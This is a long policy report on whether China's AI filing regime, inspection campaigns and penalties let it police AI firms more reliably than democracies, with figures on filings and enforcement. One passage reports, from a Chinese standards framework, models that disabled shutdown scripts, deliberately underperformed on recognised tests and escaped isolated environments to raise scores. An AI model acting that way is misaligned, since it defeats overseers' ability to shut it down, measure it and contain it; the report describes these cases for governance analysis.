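# Can authoritarian states police their AI firms more reliably than democracies?

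## The claim, and what policing an AI firm requires

Governments have begun to set rules for companies that build artificial intelligence. Some are content rules, which limit what an AI system may say or show. Others are capability rules, which limit what a system may be able to do, such as help someone build a weapon, or how much computing power a company may use to train it. In China, a company must submit a public AI service to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online services, and the CAC must accept it before launch, a procedure called *bei'an*, or filing. No general law in the United States or the European Union requires official acceptance before a company launches a chatbot, though companies there have other duties and face fines and lawsuits if they neglect them.

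This contrast lies behind the claim that an authoritarian state such as China can make its AI companies obey rules more dependably than a democracy can. The claim matters most for plans to limit AI by international agreement. *Taking control* (2023), for example, describes a scheme in which national regulators monitor the development of frontier models (the most capable models at the time), raise an alarm when the risk passes an acceptable level, and then halt the work or withdraw the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that countries agree to stop dangerous advances in capability until developers can make them safely. Because no world police force exists to enforce such an agreement, Beijing would have to hold DeepSeek and Alibaba to it, and Washington would have to do the same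 with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each government would want some reason to believe that the other was doing its part.

### The claim at its strongest

A concrete version of the claim is that China could add safety conditions to its existing filing procedure, whereas a democracy might first have to create an approval process. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Chinese regulators add two conditions for approval. The developer would have to adopt a frontier safety policy, which names dangerous capabilities and commits the company in advance to particular precautions if a model reaches them. The model would also have to pass tests for those capabilities.

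Miles Kodama, speaking personally and not for the co-authors, argues more bluntly that Chinese regulators plainly have the legal authority and operational capacity to impose such rules, since they already make companies obey content rules far more burdensome than any Western rule on catastrophic risk. Kodama also complains that none of the leading Chinese companies has published a safety policy, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that China's existing measures mainly address content and security harms and largely leave out catastrophic risk.

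Other advantages are speed and close contact with companies. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 interview, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, compared how the American and Chinese governments would handle a model that was very good at cyberattacks. American officials had spent April to July working out which office was in charge. In China, Sheehan said, companies already run a set of tests before release, send the results to the CAC and give it access to the model. At least until a year or two earlier, CAC officials had also called in the companies' policy staff for weekly talks. Sheehan thought a company would be acting self-destructively if it released a much stronger model without warning them. Kevin Xu, the other guest, said no Chinese company had ever skipped the warning or the registration.

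Chinese regulators can also pull a service quickly, and the Communist Party has a presence inside many companies. In its strongest form, the claim is that a Chinese firm has almost no room to defy an order that Beijing cares about, while an American firm can sue, lobby Congress or wait for the next election.

Jordan Schneider, who conducted the interview, doubted that much of this had been put to use. He said that Chinese regulation had so far changed little in how AI companies operate, and that the first government action against a model provider with a real worldwide effect had been American. In June 2026, a US export control order led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions some weeks later (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions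 on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). The order rules out the crude form of the claim, that democracies cannot make a leading AI firm act quickly.

### The case against

*Local detours on a narrow path* gives the fullest reply. The essay examines how a proposed AI treaty would fare in Chinese politics. The campaign group Control.AI wrote the treaty, *A Narrow Path*, which would ban the most powerful models for twenty years and give national regulators the power to stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. The treaty assumes that those regulators will be largely independent of politics. The essay sets out four ways enforcement could fail in China.

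One risk is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry or its political patrons. In the essay's scenario, officials first let a company under-report a training run, then accept a test on which the model has deliberately underperformed, and end up complicit in a project the treaty forbids. The essay's best-known real example is Ant Group, the financial technology company whose share sale the Chinese securities regulator blocked at the last minute in 2020, after the company's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. The essay takes this as evidence that a nominally autonomous agency follows the wishes of political leaders. That seems right, but the case also supports the other side, because a government that can stop such a large share sale has ample power over firms. The case doesn't show whether officials would use that power whenever a firm broke a rule,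 even if the leadership was pleased with the firm.

Local officials may also have reasons to enforce the rules weakly. The central government writes the rules, but local officials do much of the enforcing, and their careers benefit from growth, investment and prestige. If a laboratory became the pride of its province, local leaders might soften its safety assessments or delay inspections, much as some of them protected polluting industries in the 2010s. Social scientists call this a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting people with other interests to carry out orders when they cannot be fully watched. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) similarly describes Chinese AI policy as appearing centrally controlled but in practice favouring decentralised innovation and competition between regions.

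Laboratories might also evade the rules without any official's help. In the essay's scenario, a company uses some grey-market chips to train several models, each below the legal limit on computing power. It passes an audit of its paperwork, then merges the models into a much more capable system. No laboratory is known to have done this, and it is not clear that merging would work so well. The essay's author expects Chinese companies to be more willing than others to try, because China has weaker legal liability and less predictable enforcement. Companies in other countries could use the same method.

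Finally, the state itself might defect. China still struggles to make the most advanced chips in quantity, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with foreign suppliers. Once it could make enough of its own, its leaders might decide that advanced AI was worth more than the treaty and order regulators to ignore violations. Democracies also abandon treaties, and the essay includes the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty among its precedents.

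*Local detours* and Kodama both think that the Chinese state could force an AI firm to comply. *Local detours* grants that strong national mandates and the Party's presence in companies could establish safety commitments inside the laboratories, provided that Beijing wanted them there. They disagree about how reliably the state would notice a breach and care about it.

### Four tasks

Policing here means finding out what firms do, deciding to act, and making them comply. Under an international agreement, a state must also satisfy other countries that it has done all this. A state can be good at one of these four tasks and poor at another.

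Officials can check compliance with some rules more easily than with others. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot a forbidden question and read the answer. Finding out whether the same system could help a novice make a pathogen takes specialists and careful tests, and a company may train a model for months before any outsider can use it. According to Sheehan, Chinese companies have historically given the CAC test results and accounts to test with, but not the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. This access is suited to inspecting a product before its public release, but officials would learn much less from it about a model that a company kept to itself.

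Whether officials are willing to act depends on what they stand to lose. The firm in breach may be the city's largest taxpayer, or the country's best hope of catching up with a rival.

The power to compel includes the legal authority to give an order and the practical means to enforce it, such as fines, arrest, removal of an app from stores, or loss of access to computing power. Most of the claim's appeal rests on this power to compel.

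To show outsiders that it has enforced its rules, a state needs evidence they can check. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek has tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results. A foreign government could hardly base its own restraint on those tests, even if they were excellent. China Media Project, which is sceptical of Beijing's record on AI safety, argues more broadly that readers should measure China's many regulations and promises against observable results.

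Arguments about China often confuse these tasks. Some people conclude from a dramatic punishment that the state compels firms consistently. The punishment shows that the state can compel a firm, but consistent enforcement would also take regular inspection and sustained will. Others conclude from the system's secrecy that little enforcement happens, when secrecy is only a reason for outsiders to be unsure.

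### Type of regime and state capacity

In this report, a state is authoritarian if voters cannot remove its rulers and if courts, journalists and opposition parties have no independent power to restrain them. A democracy has both of these checks. Countries fall on a scale between the two, with China near the authoritarian end and the United States and the members of the European Union well towards the democratic end. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, says that courts, researchers, journalists and civic groups help to shape American AI policy, whereas the Chinese state suppresses dissent and gives people little say. These outside actors can hinder enforcement, as when a court delays a regulator for years, but they can also help it, as when a reporter or former employee reveals a breach that no inspector would have found.

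State capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, is separate from regime type. A poor dictatorship may employ nobody who can test a frontier model, while a rich democracy may employ hundreds of people who can. China combines authoritarian rule with high capacity, so a good Chinese record of policing AI firms would not by itself show that authoritarian rule was the cause. Legal design also needs to be distinguished from regime type. Requiring approval before launch is not unique to authoritarian states, since democracies require it for medicines and aircraft and could require it for AI.

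The CAC draws some of its capacity as a regulator from its place in the regime. It is both a Communist Party organ and a state agency, and DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) quotes the official phrase for this arrangement, "a single institution with two nameplates". Under its Party name, it is the office of a commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and official lists place it directly under the Party's Central Committee. Under its state name, it issues rules and fines, and the State Council, China's cabinet, formally appoints its leaders. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) reports the most recent appointment, of a new deputy director in September 2026. The CAC grew out of the Party's propaganda system, which helps to explain its attention to content, and its rank gives its orders unusual weight. Unlike most Chinese regulators,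 it publishes neither its budget nor its internal structure.

### When a firm finds it worth complying

A simple model from the economics of crime shows how the tasks fit together. Take a firm that cares only about money. Let *G* be what it gains by breaking a rule, *F* the penalty if the state catches and punishes it, and *p* the probability that this happens. The firm complies when

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*

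Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would gain 50 million yuan by skipping a safety test. A fine of 10 million would not deter it, because even if it were certain to be caught, it would still come out 40 million ahead. If regulators also confiscated the gain, the fine would deter the company only once the chance of punishment reached about 83%. If the penalty were instead closure, at a cost to the owners of 2 billion yuan, a 2.5% chance of closure would be enough, because 2.5% of 2 billion is 50 million.

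The claim rests on this arithmetic, and real penalties differ about as widely as the invented ones. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion. California's SB 53, a 2025 law requiring large developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, has a maximum penalty of $1 million, and New York's similar RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Zhang and colleagues. Neither state's fine would deter a firm that cared only about money from a breach worth tens of millions. Real companies also fear lawsuits, orders of the kind Anthropic received, and lost customers, so the statutory fines understate what an American firm has at stake.

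A very large penalty can still fail to make companies obey a particular rule. The CAC withheld its full decision on DiDi, citing national security, and DigiChina points out that this left other companies without guidance. They learned that angering the regulator is expensive, but learned much less about which conduct to avoid.

The objections in *Local detours* mostly concern *p*, which is the probability that officials notice a breach multiplied by the probability that they then choose to punish it. If officials notice one breach in five and, because the firm is valuable to them, punish one in ten of those, *p* is 2%, the expected cost of cheating is 40 million yuan, and the company cheats despite the threat of closure. If they punished half of the breaches they noticed, the expected cost would be 200 million yuan and the company would comply.

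A government may also be less willing to impose a larger penalty, since closing a large company hurts the city and the ministry that depend on it. A 2% chance of closure was not enough to deter a firm with 50 million yuan to gain, but a fine of 200 million yuan would be if the firm put its chance of paying at 30%, because the expected cost would be 60 million.

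## Registration and approval before launch in China

A company in China that wants to offer the public a chatbot built on its own language model normally goes through two procedures before launch. One is algorithm registration, for which it fills out an online form about the service. In the other, which Chinese lawyers call large-model filing, officials try out the chatbot. If Chinese regulators know more than Western ones about AI products before launch, it is mostly because of these trials.

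The written rules are milder than a requirement for approval before launch. A 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks a user's next video or news item, requires a security assessment and gives companies ten working days after starting a service to register it. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI also require a security assessment and use the same registration procedure. Both cover services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization". Neither defines these terms, and officials apply them to almost every chatbot or image generator open to the public.

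For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and found that officials had added the testing stage on their own initiative. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

### From the first form to the filing number

To register an algorithm, the company uploads its business licence and the identity papers of its legal representative and the employee responsible for the algorithm. It also describes the model and its data, assesses the risks on a template for generative AI, and lists every way users can access the model. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes the official check at this stage as procedural. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise thought it was largely a formality.

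The filing is harder. The company submits it to the CAC office in its home province with five attachments: a security self-assessment, the service agreement for users, the rules its staff follow when they label training data, a list of blocked keywords, and a set of test questions. The chatbot must refuse some of the questions and answer others, so a company cannot pass by building one that refuses everything remotely sensitive.

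A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set the technical baseline since 2025. According to Sabio's guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, published by a company that sells help with the procedure, the standard covers the origin and filtering of training data, hidden back doors in the model, and new assessments after major updates.

The company then gives the provincial office test accounts. Officials, or outside agencies working for them, question the chatbot. If they dislike its answers, the company retunes the model and they test it again. The CAC does not publish what it tests, but all of Bit Wise's contacts agreed that content is the top priority. Some said provincial officials ran their own tests, while others said they only forwarded documents to Beijing. Practice may differ by province. Sabio warns that filings often stall because a safeguard described in the paperwork is missing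 or does not work in the test version. A full filing can take several months, with no guaranteed time limit.

Once officials are satisfied, the company receives a filing number and the CAC adds the service to a public list. The company must display the number and the model's name in the product. Foreign companies go through the same procedure. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services running on phones, including Apple Intelligence, had completed filing.

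A company that builds on somebody else's filed model has an easier route. If a travel app passes its customers' questions to a filed model, the local CAC office registers the app and the company avoids a full filing, even if it writes its own instructions for the model. If the company retrains the model on its own data, or runs its own copy of a downloadable one, it will probably need to file in full. An app that calls a foreign model with no Chinese filing generally cannot use the easier route. The arrangement saves officials a good deal of inspection, because they can examine one model and let hundreds of products rely on the result. But if they miss a fault in that model, all of those products may have it too.

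### The numbers

The latest count comes from a notice that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued on 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier totals below also come from CAC announcements, as reported by Bit Wise, Sabio and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Subtracting MLex's 2025 additions gives the figures for the end of 2024.

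| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | not available |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registration, the lighter route, is growing faster than full filing. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 applications, while 133 services completed the full filing. That is still about two full filings a day, and each may involve several rounds of testing. The work is also concentrated in Beijing, which had 325 filed services by 28 October, about a quarter of the national total, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

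Pi and colleagues give a much larger number, 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities by November 2025, because they counted algorithm registrations, including those for recommendation and search. About 67% of the entries, or some 3,900, were for generative services offered directly to users. At the end of that year, filed services and registered applications together totaled only 1,183. Some companies were presumably still waiting, and others may have registered products that never needed a filing, so the gap does not measure evasion. But many more generative services had evidently completed the online form than officials had tested.

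### A licence or a formality?

By 2024, two scholars of Chinese AI policy had described the system in nearly opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many AI firms no longer needed a licence before launch and only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that officials treated registration more like licensing, because they accepted a registration only once they were satisfied with the model's safety and security.

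Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account of the filing. Officials had access to the product before the public did, and could keep it offline until the company changed it. Zhang's description fits algorithm registration. It would also fit much of the lighter route for applications, which was still small when Sheehan and Zhang were writing. They probably disagreed partly because one Chinese word, *bei'an*, was used for both the form and the test.

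One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company could not really fail, because if officials were unhappy it adjusted the model and tried again, though some companies might repeat this process for a long time. The CAC publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45% had completed the filing. However, academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

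A regulator that can withhold acceptance indefinitely has the main power of a licensing authority without some of the usual constraints. It does not have to publish a pass mark or issue a reasoned refusal that a company could challenge. This gives the CAC great power over any single firm but makes consistent treatment harder. The lawyers said that companies' experiences might differ and that a procedure could change within three months.

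The interviews are more than two years old, and parts of the process are now more settled. Officials and companies have a national standard to work from. Pi and colleagues classify the Chinese system as approval before market entry, in which launching a service without a filing number is illegal, but they found no explicit legal basis for the in-person stage of consultation and testing.

A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and was considering whether to limit thorough checks to high-risk models. That August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs. The number of filed services has since grown more than sixfold. Officials may have hired more testers, become quicker with practice, or started checking less closely, but the published totals don't show which.

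### What officials can check

Companies give the regulator far more information than it publishes. A public entry in the algorithm register lists little more than the company, the product, the type of algorithm, its purpose and a registration number. The CAC releases these entries in batches as Word documents, with no searchable database. DeepSeek had only two entries, and the earlier one dates from June 2024, seven months before the company released the model that made it famous. That entry does not show whether officials tested the famous model.

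Britain's register, which Pi and colleagues chose for comparison, is easier to read but covers only the public sector's own algorithms. Anyone can search its detailed descriptions, but no official verifies them. According to a 2022 entry, a police tool that graded the risk of domestic abuse would undergo an impact assessment before use, but the assessment had still not appeared by 2025. People outside government could see that it was missing. In China only officials can notice such a gap, so oversight depends heavily on how well they can judge what companies send them.

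There is little evidence on whether Chinese officials can verify what companies submit, and most of it is discouraging. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) concluded from the user manual for the early register that companies had to name their training datasets but did not have to hand over their code. They also cited a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. This evidence predates the large-model filing, and officials have had four years to learn since then. In 2026, Pi and colleagues still thought it uncertain whether the authorities could fully verify the detailed submissions that the filing requires, though they worked mainly from public documents and could not observe a review.

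In September 2026, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's own data and technology centre, acknowledged that compliance testing needed improvement. Speaking in a state television report, CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang said that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, for back doors in open-source components and for the strength of models' safeguards. All three bear on what the filing is supposed to examine. Officials may sometimes run such tests, but evidently they do not yet do so routinely.

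Updates are another weak point. Companies have ten working days to report a change in the information they filed, and the 2025 standard calls for a new assessment after a major update. Yet the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded a change to only one filed service in September and October 2026, when its list had more than a thousand services and developers worldwide were replacing their models every few months. The agency's notice may count only changes to details such as a service's name or owner. If it also covers model updates, most of them are reaching users without being filed again.

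### What the gate misses

A company has to file only if it offers a service to the public in mainland China. It can train a model without filing, and according to Sabio the procedure generally does not cover systems used only by the company's own employees or kept for research. A laboratory could therefore finish its most capable model and use it to help develop the next one for months before the rules required it to tell the CAC anything. Bit Wise says the CAC appears to stay in touch with companies after their products go online, so it might hear about such a model anyway, but it would be relying on the company to be candid.

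This omission matters little for content rules, because an offensive answer that only employees see does no public harm. But it may be the most serious gap in the system for capability rules. The clearest evidence comes from *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which experts at TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote under the CAC's guidance. Drawing on industry reports, the framework describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to carry on with a task, and models that deliberately did worse on a test after recognising it as one. It also describes models that broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems while trying to raise their test scores. An inspection just before public launch would come too late to prevent a break-in during testing.

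Products for customers abroad are also exempt, since the Interim Measures cover services to users in mainland China. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while waiting for their filing. Industry insiders said that officials interpreted "public" broadly enough to cover some products for business customers, but the boundary was unclear.

It is also unclear how far the procedure applies to downloadable weights. The rules cover services, and a company that only posts weights is arguably not providing one. Anyone who uses a downloaded model to run a public chatbot in China has to file that chatbot, but running the same model privately or in another country requires no filing. In practice, the large Chinese developers also run their own chatbots in China, so they deal with the CAC anyway, and officials could informally pressure them before a release.

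Officials can do little once a model's weights have been released. They can order a company to switch off its chatbot, but they cannot recall copies of the model from computers around the world. TC260's experts acknowledge that users may remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that no developer can repair every copy. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers have promoted downloadable weights partly on the grounds that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify the models. The same access has one advantage for policing, since it would let a regulator, or a foreign government, test a model without its developer's permission, although only after its public release.

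### From content rules to capability rules

Kodama's argument from content rules to rules on catastrophic risk is strong on legal authority, at least for public products. The Interim Measures require a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions", which leaves room for new tests. The CAC has widened the procedure before, from recommendation algorithms to generative AI. The services filed in September and October 2026 included three that run on phones and one that imitates human companionship. Pi and colleagues borrow the term "regulatory scaffolding" for this kind of structure, because officials can add requirements to it without building a new system each time.

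A new requirement also would not have to begin as law. The "T" in GB/T 45654-2025 means the standard is only recommended, but Pi and colleagues found that it is the de facto benchmark for filing. A company that ignored it would risk delaying its launch. The CAC could make a test for dangerous capabilities just as hard to avoid. But it would probably need new legal powers to require the test for models that a company never offers to the public, because there would be no launch to delay.

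The argument is weaker on testing, because a pass rate that is good enough for censoring content may be useless for guarding against a rare and dangerous capability. To take an invented figure, suppose a chatbot answers one in every hundred questions it should refuse. A censor might tolerate that, since one sentence on a banned subject does limited damage. But a person who wanted instructions for a weapon could ask a hundred times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

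A refusal also shows only that the model declined to answer. To learn what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards, testers must bypass those safeguards, give the model tools and time, and have specialists judge whether the result would work. They must also allow for models that perform below their ability when they detect a test. Keyword lists and banks of forbidden questions help little with this. Content testing has given the CAC access to companies and practice in making them fix problems, both of which would be useful, but not a laboratory that can measure whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen.

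Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of the planned talks between Washington and Beijing on AI safety, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in China, in which the bodies that know most about testing models have little power and the powerful ones cannot test frontier models. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) controls the filing procedure, and its warnings are likely to reach the top leadership quickly. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, while the National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning and data centres. The police and the intelligence service have their own cyber experts. None of these bodies is clearly in charge of judging the risks of frontier models.

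Much of China's expertise in testing AI models is in research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. Several institutes belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, but this network does not test models itself and has no power to stop a release. Asia Society saw no sign that Chinese institutes had arranged with the security agencies to test models under classified conditions. The institutes would need such arrangements for some of the most important tests, because specialists cannot easily check a model's advice on nuclear weapons without using classified information.

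The United States has a related problem. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more experience evaluating frontier models than any other American agency, but it works through voluntary agreements with companies and cannot block a launch. China would need to connect its experts to an approval process that already exists, while the United States would need to create one. China's task looks easier in principle, but it would mean choosing one ministry over its rivals, and Asia Society describes unclear responsibility among agencies as a familiar pattern in Chinese government.

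Chinese regulators' concerns about AI have grown to include much more than censorship. Framework 3.0, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026, warns about models that improve themselves and about development too fast for people to foresee or control. It also calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic risks. It is the third version in three years, and the 2025 version already covered loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

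The framework is guidance, however, and companies are free to depart from it. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators could still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). In the same interview, the presenter said the framework drew red lines around downloading and using open-source models. If the CAC wrote parts of the framework into the filing, those parts could become binding in practice, much as the 2025 standard did. Officials may hesitate to do so, because the framework's principles make promoting AI innovation the first priority and recommend regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can try new things and correct mistakes under supervision.

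A national AI law could go further. The National Development and Reform Commission said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on one, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). In November it repeated the promise and said the country would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Taken literally, the whole life cycle includes training and internal use, which the filing procedure does not now cover. A law could require companies to report large training runs and let a named body test models before anyone uses them, even inside the company. If it only gave the present procedure a firmer legal basis, a laboratory could still train and use a frontier model without showing it to any official.

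## Inspection campaigns and penalties after launch in China

The filing procedure controls only the companies that go through it. To find services that never filed or that broke the rules after filing, Chinese officials rely heavily on campaigns, in which they spend a few months searching for and punishing one kind of misconduct. The CAC calls its internet campaigns *Qinglang*, or "clear and bright". One in late 2025 targeted livestreamers who manipulate viewers into sending tips. Within a month, officials had acted against more than 73,000 livestream rooms, according to *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird. Another campaign in 2025 targeted AI, and a larger one followed in 2026.

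### How a campaign runs

On 30 April 2026 the CAC announced a four-month campaign. According to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026), the first phase targeted failure to complete the filing, weak safety checks, unsafe training data, missing labels on AI-generated content, and "data poisoning", which means planting material so that models will learn from it. The second phase targeted what people made with AI, such as fake news, impersonations and videos harmful to children. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that the CAC also wanted less "digital swill", its term for low-grade AI material.

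Provincial CAC offices then did the searching, using different methods. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), the official notice on the first phase, describes a system in Beijing that combined companies' own checks with routine patrols, automated screening and tips. Jiangsu opened a channel for public complaints. Guangdong sent officials to companies and summoned managers to what Chinese regulators call interviews, where officials explain what is wrong and expect the company to fix it.

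Many cases probably end with such an interview. In Changsha, a provincial capital, regulators held 259 of them in 2025 and penalised 15 companies, according to MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases*. Those figures cover internet rules in general, so the proportion for AI companies may differ.

Online platforms did much of the removal themselves. Huawei's app store began checking whether AI apps had a filing and proper labels. In the second phase, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), Weibo and other platforms expanded the databases of faces and voices they use to detect impersonation, and published a total of 46 notices about what they had removed, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Relying on a few app stores and social networks lets the CAC cover far more products than its own staff could check, at little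 cost. But it also means that companies police themselves. ByteDance removes unlabelled AI videos from Douyin, yet in April 2026 officials punished ByteDance's own video editor for failing to label AI content properly.

At the end of each phase, the CAC publishes totals, a few examples, and praise for companies that cooperated. It masks most of the characters in the names of the accounts and apps it punished, so outsiders can rarely check what happened to them afterwards.

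### What the totals can prove

The 2025 campaign ran for three months and also had two phases. The first lasted about as long as the first phase in 2026, and Jiang (2025) reported its results in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*.

| Phase | AI products | Items of content | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | over 3,500 | over 960,000 | over 3,700 |
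| 2026, first | over 14,000 | over 6 million | over 26,000 |
| 2026, second | over 2,400 (mainly sites and apps) | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 |

Some Chinese coverage, such as 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026), reported the 5.61 million as the total since the campaign began. That cannot be right if the earlier notice was accurate, because the first phase alone had passed 6 million.

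Between the two first phases, the number of products rose fourfold and the number of accounts sevenfold. Officials may have searched harder, or there may have been more AI to find. China gained 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28% more than in the same period of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*.

The count of 14,000 products is about nine times the 1,586 filings and registrations that companies had completed by the end of June 2026. The two figures count different things, so the gap doesn't show that most AI products in China had been operating illegally. The 14,000 include AI agents, which are often characters or assistants that someone has set up on a platform using the platform's model. Agents may well make up most of the total. In the 2025 campaign, Shanghai alone took down about 2,700 of them, according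 to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). The national count of products was then about 3,500. Many of these agents broke content rules and would not have needed a filing of their own.

It is also unclear how many of the 14,000 products went offline. A state-run German-language site reported in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026) that officials had removed all of them. The Chinese notice uses a vaguer verb, *chuzhi* ("dealt with"), for the products, but in the same sentence it uses the ordinary word for taking something down for 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets. So officials probably let some of the products stay online after corrections.

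The totals show that Chinese officials and platforms can find and act against thousands of AI products within about ten weeks, and that many products were breaking some rule before the campaign, nearly three years after the Interim Measures took effect. A compliance rate cannot be calculated from them, because nobody has published the number of AI products open to the Chinese public. The share found at fault would be 70% if there were 20,000 products, but 0.7% if there were 2 million, counting every agent. An outsider would need that total, or an inspection of a random sample, to estimate the rate.

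Shanghai accounted for roughly three-quarters of the products and 85% of the deleted content in the 2025 results, though it published its figures eight days before the national ones. The main reason might be that large platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili have their headquarters there, but officials elsewhere might also have made less effort. The published figures are compatible with either explanation.

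### Two AI cases and the law behind them

On 15 September 2026, two weeks after the campaign's final totals came out, the CAC published ten cases as a warning to other companies. The notice, which Xinhua carried in full, is more informative than the totals because it gives the facts, the rules and the penalty for each case, though not the companies' names. Eight cases concerned ordinary data protection and cybersecurity, such as a website with a weak administrator password, and two concerned AI.

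A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, that offered AI chat and image generation. The company had not put visible labels on the AI's output or hidden labels in the files, and it had not carried out the required security assessment. Officials ordered the mini-program offline.

A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed customers' questions to several other companies' models, a business known in China as an "API relay". It too had skipped the security assessment. The local CAC office ordered the company to correct this, issued a warning, and said it had dealt strictly with the people responsible. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, drew the lesson that a company cannot leave all its legal duties to the developer of the model it uses.

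The CAC reported fines in six of the eight other cases, including one against a property company that had stored customers' faces without their consent. It reported no fine in either AI case and did not explain why one company lost its product while the other got a warning, although both had skipped the assessment. The missing labels may explain the difference, or the Sichuan officials may have been stricter.

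The lack of fines may have a legal explanation. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, and the new Article 20 is the law's first mention of AI. But the article sets no detailed duties for companies, as The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes. Those duties are mostly in lower-ranking rules such as the Interim Measures, under which officials apply the penalties in higher laws. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can only issue warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the problem, and then suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

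The Cybersecurity Law allows much heavier penalties, at least when a company fails to stop content that the law bans. Officials can fine the company up to 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. In those cases they can also suspend its business, close its website or app, and revoke its licences. If the consequences are especially serious, they can fine the company up to 10 million yuan and a responsible manager up to 1 million.

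Ten million yuan is about US$1.4 million, not far above the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53. Fines under this law therefore don't support the belief that China threatens AI companies with far heavier punishment. The much larger fine on DiDi was possible because Chinese privacy law allows penalties of up to 5% of a company's annual turnover. An AI developer would risk a fine on that scale only if its case involved personal data. For most breaches of the AI rules, the serious threat to a company is losing its product.

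### Have officials punished a leading developer?

The clearest case involves ByteDance, which makes Doubao, one of China's leading chatbots. In April 2026 the CAC announced action against three other ByteDance products for failing to label AI content properly: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the companion app Cat Box and the image generator Instant Dream AI. According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026), the local office interviewed the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and punished the people responsible. Chen and Cash reported for Reuters that the regulator gave no details of the penalties.

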